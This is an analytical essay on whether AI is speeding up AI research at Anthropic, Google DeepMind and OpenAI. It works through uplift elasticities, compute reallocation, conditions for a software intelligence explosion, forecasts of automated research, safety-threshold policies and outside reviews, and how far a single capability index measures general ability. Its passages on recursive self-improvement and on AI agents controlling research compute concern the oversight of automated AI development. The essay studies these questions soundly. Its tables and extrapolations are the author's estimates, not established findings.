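Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its overall progress would require an uplift in researchers' productivity roughly ten times what it then saw. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4, so the estimate implies a required uplift of about 40. Cotra puts the required uplift at roughly 10. An analyst can compare such figures by calculating the elasticity, the percentage by which overall progress speeds up for each 1 percent increase in uplift. If doubling progress requires an uplift of U, the average elasticity is ln 2 / ln U.

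| Estimate | Uplift for a doubling | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | 0.42 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | 8 | 0.33 |
| Cotra | 10 | 0.30 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40 | 0.19 |

Kwa (2026) gets the lowest figure by applying Greenblatt's exponents to all progress, without a separate contribution from training compute. The other differences come mainly from the labour exponent and the software share. The next table gives the uplift that doubles overall progress under various combinations.

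| Labour exponent | All progress from software | Two-thirds | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Cotra's reasoning follows the second row. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches a software share of two-thirds or a half. She widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, which makes the labour exponent 0.5, so the required uplift is the square of that range, or 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10 because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

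Anthropic's figure is close to the top right corner of the table. Reaching it requires both a labour exponent at the bottom of Greenblatt's plausible range and a software share of only a half. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made these assumptions. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace of progress. His constants give a multiplier of 5.4, although he warns that the formula may fail for increases above about thirtyfold.

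He also suggests a more charitable reading, in which 40 is a point on the survey's loose scale. If staff answered 4 when the true uplift was 1.55, then 40, ten times as much, would correspond to a true uplift of about 16. With a software share of two-thirds, that would imply a labour exponent of 0.33, which is low but not extreme.

#### Working backwards from the measured pace

The formula can also be used to infer uplift from overall progress. METR's central estimates imply that AI was multiplying Anthropic's overall progress by about 1.7 in October, which requires an uplift of 3.7 under Greenblatt's constants. Informal staff polls that month averaged an uplift of 12, which would give a multiplier of 2.9 under the same constants. Either the polls overstated uplift about threefold, or labour matters less than Greenblatt assumes. With Anthropic's April elasticity, an uplift of 12 gives a multiplier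 of 1.6, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's estimates.

Cotra notes that the polls agree well with her estimate of 10. This agreement only weakly supports her model, because participants in METR's first productivity trial considerably overestimated their speed-up, and the polls may share that error.

### Experiment compute that grew along with uplift

All these calculations assume that AI changes only labour. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well.

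The incentive follows from Greenblatt's formula. If uplift rises to 4 and experiment compute stays the same, an extra experiment adds 2.1 times (4^0.55) as much to research effort as it did before. If the price of compute has not changed, the company should keep buying until an extra experiment adds no more than it did at the start, which happens when experiment compute has also quadrupled. Research effort has then quadrupled too, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase and compute for 45 percent.

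Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result as 44 percent of the acceleration from AI, 36 percent from experiment compute and 20 percent unexplained.

His argument would make the measured pace easier to reconcile with modest estimates of uplift. If experiment compute grows in proportion, an uplift of 2.5 is enough to double overall progress when the software share is two-thirds, and an uplift of 3 is enough when it is half. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5.

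#### Objections to the even scale-up

The price of compute probably rises as a company uses more of it. To get more, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take chips from training and paying customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that AI's share of the combined gain reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Greenblatt's formula gives the same answer. At such prices, a company with an uplift of 4 would increase its experiment compute by only about half.

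A company may also be slow to move its computers between uses. For AI to account for 80 percent, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because dividing up compute is a constant concern for the company. AI could also account for 80 percent if labour had an exponent of about 0.9, but AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they divide their budgets sensibly, the labour exponent should be below 0.55.

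A more basic question is whether Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The old slope already reflects rapid growth of this kind. So Tadepalli's argument holds only if experiment compute rose above its previous path, either because total compute grew faster or because a larger share went to experiments.

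Anthropic could settle the point by publishing how it allocated its compute in each quarter since 2024. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* began reporting this allocation, but a single snapshot cannot show a change.

#### Dividing the credit

Even complete figures would leave AI's share ambiguous, because the effects of labour and compute multiply. If uplift and experiment compute both rise to 4 times their old levels, software progress runs at 4 times its old pace. With the uplift alone it would run at 2.1 times, and with the compute alone at 1.9 times. AI's share of the gain therefore depends on whether the uplift is measured against the old pace or against the pace with the extra compute.

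| Comparison | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| AI without the extra compute, against neither | 38% |
| Logarithmic split by exponents | 55% |
| Both, against the extra compute without AI | 71% |
| Both, against neither, because without AI the company would not have bought the compute | 100% |

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have used something like the last comparison, which credits AI with the effects of compute that became worth buying only because of AI. That would be a reasonable way to judge whether the acceleration would have happened without AI. The first comparison is more useful for predicting what happens if chips run short or a government limits research compute.

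The choice also affects Anthropic's safety threshold. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of the company's policy requires the pace of progress to double, plausibly because AI is automating research rather than because compute or other inputs are growing faster. She judges that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If much of the gain came from extra experiment compute, her judgement depends on whether that compute counts under the policy as a separate input or as a result of automation.

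### When a speed-up compounds

A lasting increase in uplift does not produce a lasting increase in slope if ideas get harder to find. Take a company whose algorithmic efficiency tripled every year before AI, with β = 0.5. Its human workforce and experiment compute keep growing at their old rates, and uplift suddenly rises to 4.

| Years after the rise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
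| Software pace relative to the old one, if uplift stays at 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Uplift needed to keep the pace at 2.1 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 39 | 123 |

With constant uplift, the line bends upward and then gradually returns to its old slope, leaving the company with a permanent lead equal to about 1.4 years of software progress at the old pace. On a chart with few models, this would be hard to tell from a jump in level. The line stays straight and steeper only if uplift roughly triples every year. So if AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration and the steeper slope lasts for several years, uplift must be growing quickly.

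Such growth need not sustain itself, since uplift might grow only because the company trains its models on more and more chips. What is usually called an intelligence explosion requires software progress to keep accelerating while computing power stays fixed.

#### The condition

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the amount of compute does not change. Let m be the percentage by which the AI research labour available to the company rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Labour is then proportional to A^m, and the formulas above give:

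growth rate of A ∝ A^(0.55m − β)

Progress accelerates if 0.55m is greater than β and fades if it is smaller. This is the same as Cunningham and colleagues' condition on E, with E = 1 + 0.55m − β.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses the condition with a ratio that analysts can estimate from past data:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

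In a period of steady growth, r equals 1/β. If compute does not limit experiments and m is 1, progress compounds when r is above 1. With fixed compute and a labour exponent of 0.55, the threshold rises to 1.8. A larger m would lower it, and m could well exceed 1, because better algorithms can make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which puts r above 1. But headcount leaves out experiment compute. Suppose that in one year the number of researchers grows by half, while efficiency and experiment compute both triple. Counting only researchers gives r = 2.7. Counting both inputs with Greenblatt's exponents gives r = 1.5, which is high enough for compounding with fixed compute only if m is at least 1.2.

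The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few methods that help more at larger scale.

Methods of the latter kind would bias r upward, because past training runs kept getting bigger and they would not grow in an explosion with fixed compute. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 computing operations, and matching it with 2025 methods would take 10^26, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, however, the new methods cut the computation needed by a factor of only 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is about a quarter smaller, which would lower an r of 1.3 to about 1. Davidson expects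 the real bias to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. He asks them to publish the figures that would show how large the bias is.

#### The shape of the curve

If E is constant, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 6 × 2^(1−E) months.

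| E | Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 93% | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 2.5 |

With E = 1.5, the doublings become so short that efficiency would go to infinity after about 20 months. With E = 1.1, it would take seven and a half years. Real efficiency has limits and would never reach infinity, but a small difference in E greatly changes how fast progress accelerates. In the first year, E = 1.1 gives 2.1 doublings, which would look just like the 2.0 of a steeper straight line. A year of index scores from one company therefore cannot establish that progress is compounding slowly, though it could give some evidence against the fastest cases.

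### Forecasts drawn from the faster slope

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She reasons that an uplift of 10 already lets a researcher do about a year's work in little more than a month, and that the resulting models will provide still more uplift. The forecast depends on compounding, which her case for a large current uplift does not establish. If uplift stopped growing at 10, the slope would eventually return to its original value.

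*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group infers from METR's assessment that AI is multiplying Anthropic's progress by 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will exist, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

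| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |

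Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. All the forecasters now expect this point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz cites a separate extrapolation by Todd, also based on Anthropic's automation data. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

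The forecast dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. The forecasts rely largely on the same few sources from one company: METR's estimate, staff reports of uplift and Anthropic's classification of its own tasks. If AI's share of the acceleration is 44 percent rather than 80 percent, for example, a doubled pace implies a multiplier of 1.3 instead of 1.7. Forecasters who expect experiment compute to keep growing alongside uplift could still use the higher figure, but they would be predicting chip supply as well as AI capabilities.

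The extrapolation from self-reports is especially sensitive to errors. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favoured extending the quantity U − 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Taken literally, the rise in Anthropic's self-reports from 4 in March to 12 in October means that U − 1 doubles every 3.7 months. It would take uplift to 100 by October 2027. If the true values were 2 and 3, the doubling time would be 7 months and uplift would not reach 100 until early 2030. (The target of 100 is arbitrary.)

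Lifland and colleagues based the full model's date on only the rare runs that matched the new estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had implied a probability below 4 percent for a multiplier of at least 1.7 in November. Keeping only the matching runs makes sense if the estimate is accurate and the model was wrong, but the low probability is also a reason to doubt the estimate, which METR itself calls highly uncertain. Someone who trusted the model fully and considered METR's evidence ten times as likely under a multiplier that high as under a lower one would raise the probability from 4 percent to only about 30 percent. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because uplift was growing more slowly in the remaining runs.

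Some of the shift in forecasts does not depend on compounding, because models that are closer to a target will reach it sooner even at a steady rate of progress. Greenblatt wrote in April that, if an uplift of 4 turned out to be real, he would shorten his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years to about 1.3. Almost all of the change would come from learning that models were already closer to automating coding than he had thought, and very little from expecting faster progress.

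### Whether computing power limits the speed-up

The strongest reason to expect the acceleration to level off is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, more labour can always make up for a lack of experiment compute, though at a diminishing rate. A lower elasticity of substitution, σ, makes this harder. The table gives the pace of software progress relative to the old pace, with experiment compute on its old path and the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

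| σ | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 12 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 2.1 | 3.9 | No ceiling |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

At an uplift of 4, the three versions are close together, so we can learn little about the ceiling from experience with modest uplift. The evidence from Anthropic fits two different cases. With σ = 1, an uplift of 3.7 produces the overall multiplier of 1.7, and there is plenty of room for further acceleration. With σ = 0.5, the self-reported uplift of 12 also produces a multiplier of 1.7, but software progress is already at 90 percent of its maximum. A good measurement of uplift would help distinguish the two cases.

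METR found no significant bottleneck apparent for the next twelve months, which counts against the second case, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting analysis. Tadepalli also points out that experiment compute may be no bottleneck simply because Anthropic can buy more of it. Buying more would not help in an explosion driven by software alone.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because Anthropic seems to have gained a lot of labour from about two years of progress on the index. For the second link, he takes METR's result as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. The result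 does not test the view he finds more plausible, which is that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

He has become slightly more confident in the third link because non-AI factors also seem to have made progress easier in late 2025. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise their view of this link the most, because something must have made the same effort more productive unless hiring or experiment compute grew unusually fast. Tadepalli's argument falls under that exception.

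Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but may still not happen, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. He estimated in an earlier version of the post that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the gains did not compound. The AI Futures Project also treats computing power as a constraint. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap on the compute devoted to improving capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

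## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI explain their gains

Only the companies know most of the inputs to these calculations, such as how much compute they use for experiments, so their public explanations are useful evidence. But the companies choose what to release, and they have commercial and legal reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

In April 2026, Anthropic denied that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress. By November, it was warning investors that it might soon cross its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, but the following month its chief said AI's help in building newer AI systems was a major factor in the lab's gains. OpenAI has mostly given examples and forecasts.

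### Anthropic's threshold

The current wording of the threshold took effect on 8 July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double the baseline rate.
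- The baseline is the higher of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect, and the fastest extended one it has observed, without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

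Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. An index that gains the same number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute would then rise twice as fast, a slope ratio of 2.

The baseline in Anthropic's policy is stricter than the one METR used. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a 19-month average that included a slow stretch, whereas the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest extended pace. Suppose the average was 15 index points a year, the fastest pace over three generations was 18, and the current pace is 28.5. The current pace is then 1.9 times the average but 1.6 times the fastest earlier pace. The policy gives no figure for the baseline, so outsiders cannot calculate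 the real ratio.

The condition on causes is more lenient because it requires only a plausible link to automation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and even a much lower share would satisfy the condition. The baseline is therefore the most disputable part of Cotra's judgement that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic revised the threshold in July, partly to clarify whether it would be met if AI did a great deal of research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed because other sources of progress were running out. Anthropic decided that it would not. In that case, there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

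Anthropic had also reworded the threshold on 2 April, five days before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic calls the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, though in the policy's own changelog it mentions "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to keep Mythos Preview below the threshold, but it both writes and applies the definition.

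Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop developing models, but the company must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers such models. It also plans stronger security and complete logs of its critical AI development work. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

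### Anthropic's position from April to November

Anthropic based its April denial on staff interviews, the timing of the gains, productivity estimates and a follow-up on early claims about Mythos Preview. In May, METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company covered Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models and rated the risk from automated research "very low".

#### The May review

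METR agreed with that rating but not with the argument for it. It would probably have disagreed with the rating too if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. With fewer than 20 respondents, a single answer changes the result by more than 5 percentage points. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other measures to give earlier warning.

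METR also objected that Anthropic had argued mainly that its models could not fully automate research, when AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could fully automate it. METR kept its overall verdict after updating its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

#### The August risk report

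Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company now said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI was making its research significantly faster. In the public version, the company described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2".

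Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blogger's review of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Failing a test can show that a model lacks a skill, but once models pass nearly all such tests, a company has to rely more on surveys and judgement, the kind of evidence that METR had criticised in May.

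METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought that calling this about 2 would have been more informative than calling it below 2.

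The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any realistic error in such an estimate. If the standard error were 0.3, for example, and errors in both directions were equally likely, the true figure would have a 46 percent chance of being above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not to almost nothing. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but gave readers a poor idea of how close to 2 the company thought it was.

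The private estimate is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April calculation, which implies that even the uplift staff reported in October would fall well short of doubling overall progress. If the August figure refers to overall progress, Anthropic had either changed its view of how productivity affects progress or found other evidence it trusted more.

In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. The review came out 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. An outside review that takes this long can correct errors in the company's account, but it comes too late to influence how the company first uses those models.

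#### The September card and the share offering

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. This was a lower bound, so it doesn't mean that the company had reduced its August estimate.

In early November, Anthropic went further in the document it filed for its share offering. Cotra quotes the company as writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Its policy counts an expected doubling of the baseline rate as well as an observed one, so if Anthropic had written that it *would* imminently see such a doubling, and the other conditions held, it would already have crossed the threshold by its own definition.

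From April to November, Anthropic moved steadily towards acknowledging a large effect. This is consistent with growing AI assistance and with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 than a year later. But the statements are not a series of measurements. The August statement compares the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, while the threshold also involves a comparison with the company's past, so a company could meet one standard and not the other.

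### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's most detailed explanation is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Its assessment of risks from automated AI research finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development as a whole. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work, but humans remain involved.

The news outlet Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and to organisational investment.

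The 88 percent figure measures how often people take part, which is a poor guide to how much faster they work, because the same figure fits very different speedups. Suppose every code change used to take a programmer the same amount of time, and the 12 percent made without people now take programmers no time. If the other 88 percent still took as long as before, programmers would get through changes 1.14 times as fast. If steering an AI system took a tenth of the time that writing the code had taken, they would be about 11 times as fast.

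Google DeepMind's steady index is more relevant to overall pace, but a single company's frontier has few data points. A slope ratio of 1.0 (no change), if as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic, would have a range of about 0.8 to 1.5. If Google DeepMind's index is no more precise than Anthropic's, it could rule out a doubling of the slope but not an increase of a quarter or a third.

Mythos Preview's score in April and Argon's score could each be a jump or the start of a steeper slope. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each explained their model's score without giving AI much credit. Extra compute explains a jump more naturally than a steeper slope. Organisational investment could produce either, depending on what the lab changed.

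#### Kavukcuoglu's interview

On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems now help researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own, and he stressed that people would continue to oversee it.

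The interview and the October report can both be right, because AI can contribute much of a company's progress without changing its pace. Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year, but would have risen by only 10 this year without AI. AI accounts for a third of this year's gain, which is a major factor by most standards, but the index is still rising at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu was also using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to cover any help AI gives in building later models, while the October finding was about the whole process accelerating.

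The two accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon. Kavukcuoglu credited AI with the recent leap in capability and with the four Gemini 4 releases from Argon on 13 October to the last on 18 November. The October report attributed Argon's lead over the trend to compute and organisational investment. Both can be true if AI helped the lab stay on its trend while compute and organisational investment lifted Argon above it. AI's contribution could instead have jumped after the report, but this is less likely because the lab must have done much of the work on these models before October.

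The faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster progress. Faisal notes that each of the four models offered a different trade-off between speed and depth. A developer can release several sizes of a model in quick succession without improving its best score any faster.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. This would be a much bigger change if the agents decide which experiments get that compute, which takes some research taste, than if they only adjust settings within limits that people have fixed, as ordinary software has long done. The share of compute they control also matters.

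The October report is better evidence than the interview on whether Google DeepMind's progress has accelerated, because it presents findings from an assessment, while the interview doesn't compare the current pace with an earlier one. The interview is better evidence that leaders at the lab consider AI's help important.

### OpenAI's examples and forecasts

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, it described the coding model as its first that was instrumental in creating itself. Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. This is recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense. OpenAI's account shows that AI was useful to its engineers by early 2026, but not how much time they saved or how much weaker the model would have been without that help.

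OpenAI gives AI less prominence in explaining its later pretraining gains. Brockman attributed the Spud model to two years of research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. When he wrote this, OpenAI's loss had already been falling steeply for months. If the company believed AI had caused most of that change, it would be odd to describe the avalanche as still to come.

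Mowshowitz nevertheless considers METR's findings at Anthropic consistent with what OpenAI has been saying. The findings do fit OpenAI's general message that AI is becoming important to AI research. It is harder to tell whether they agree on the size of the speed-up, because examples of useful help are compatible with a factor of 1.1 or 2.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, sets a much higher threshold for acceleration. In the April 2025 version, the higher of the two levels for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or AI that brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. A company whose pace had doubled could therefore be at Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's. A model reaches the lower level if its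 effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

### Comparing the three

The companies' statements differ in what they measure, what they compare it with and how far outsiders can check them.

| Company | Main measures | Comparison | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Index slope, staff estimates, merged code | Its fastest extended pace without much AI help | METR saw internal data, but the company redacted much of the evidence |
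| Google DeepMind | Internal index, human involvement in code changes | The earlier trend of its index | Its October report has no separate section on outside testing of this finding |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss, examples | Its own earlier models | Others can analyse the published losses but cannot repeat the test, which uses private code |

Similar companies could describe their progress very differently because they compare it with different things. If AI were offsetting a natural slowdown at two companies, one might report that AI had greatly increased its progress and the other that its progress had not accelerated. Neither would have crossed the threshold under the definition Anthropic adopted in July.

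Anthropic has allowed the most detailed outside investigation of this question. Under its policy, formal reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company and must assess its redactions as well as its reasoning. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time.

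Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. But the change narrows one internal check, because employees who can compare the private and public versions are among the few people who could notice a difference like the one in August.

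#### Reasons to claim and to deny

A company that credits AI with its progress is also advertising its product. Customers may conclude that a model good enough to help build its successor can do their work too, and investors may expect the company's lead to grow. The claim can also support a political position. In September, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and his first concern was that AI was doing more and more of the work on its own successors. Readers could take the claim as a warning or as marketing, depending on whether they agree with Amodei.

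Companies also have reasons to deny that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Admitting this could bring new duties under a company's own policy and attract regulators' attention. Crediting human researchers or compute avoids this, and may please the researchers. Anthropic's duties are limited, however, so its policy gives it only a moderate incentive to report that it is below the threshold.

The setting of a statement affects what it is evidence of. In a share offering, a company risks lawsuits if it leaves out an important danger, but risks little by warning about one that never arrives. The phrase "may imminently meet" is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but not of how likely Anthropic thought it was. Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a financial newspaper about a series of product launches, which gave him reason to claim momentum and to offer his assurance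 about human oversight.

Google DeepMind's October denial is more ambiguous. The lab gave up a chance to boast about its newest model, which makes the denial more credible. But the denial appeared in a safety report, where a finding of little acceleration supports the case that the model is safe to release.

August is the only time an outside group has described both the public and private versions of one of these statements. Anthropic's public position had a real basis, but it left out an important qualification, which made the company seem further from its threshold. One case is not enough to correct other companies' statements by a fixed amount, but it does suggest reading "not yet" and "no significant" as summaries of a range, and asking how much of that range lies past the threshold.

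## Whether a steeper index means more general ability

A developer can raise its index score by making its models better at everything, or by making them much better at the kinds of task that the benchmarks emphasise. The index can't show which of these happened, because its formula gives each model a single capability score. The formula assumes, without testing, that a common factor underlies performance across the benchmarks.

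A simplified index that averages four fields shows the problem. The table gives the points a company's best model gains per year.

| | Maths | Coding | Writing | Visual work | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Broad acceleration | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Narrow acceleration | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The slope ratio is 1.5 in both of the lower rows, but in the last row the company's models become more lopsided every year. Models could also become more rounded without any bend in the index, if progress in maths and coding slowed while writing and visual work caught up.

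A high ECI score requires some breadth. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. But a model could still score high while being weak in fields that the benchmarks don't cover.

### How much a single component explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how well one dimension describes the scores behind the ECI. It uses principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

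The first component captured about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, so it is close to an overall average. The analysis may exaggerate the component's share because many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more alike than they are.

To check whether the other components were more than noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second was borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities.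 The company concentrated on agentic coding, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A similar split was visible in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering.

In human testing, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in a varied set of tests, which looks similar to the result for AI. But psychologists usually compare people of about the same age or adjust the scores for age. Epoch AI's data mixes models released a year or more apart, which is more like testing six-year-olds alongside sixteen-year-olds. In such a group, the scores on almost any two tests would correlate.

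Even among people, a general factor does not prove that there is a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can also arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent abilities.

### Why correlated scores are weak evidence of one ability

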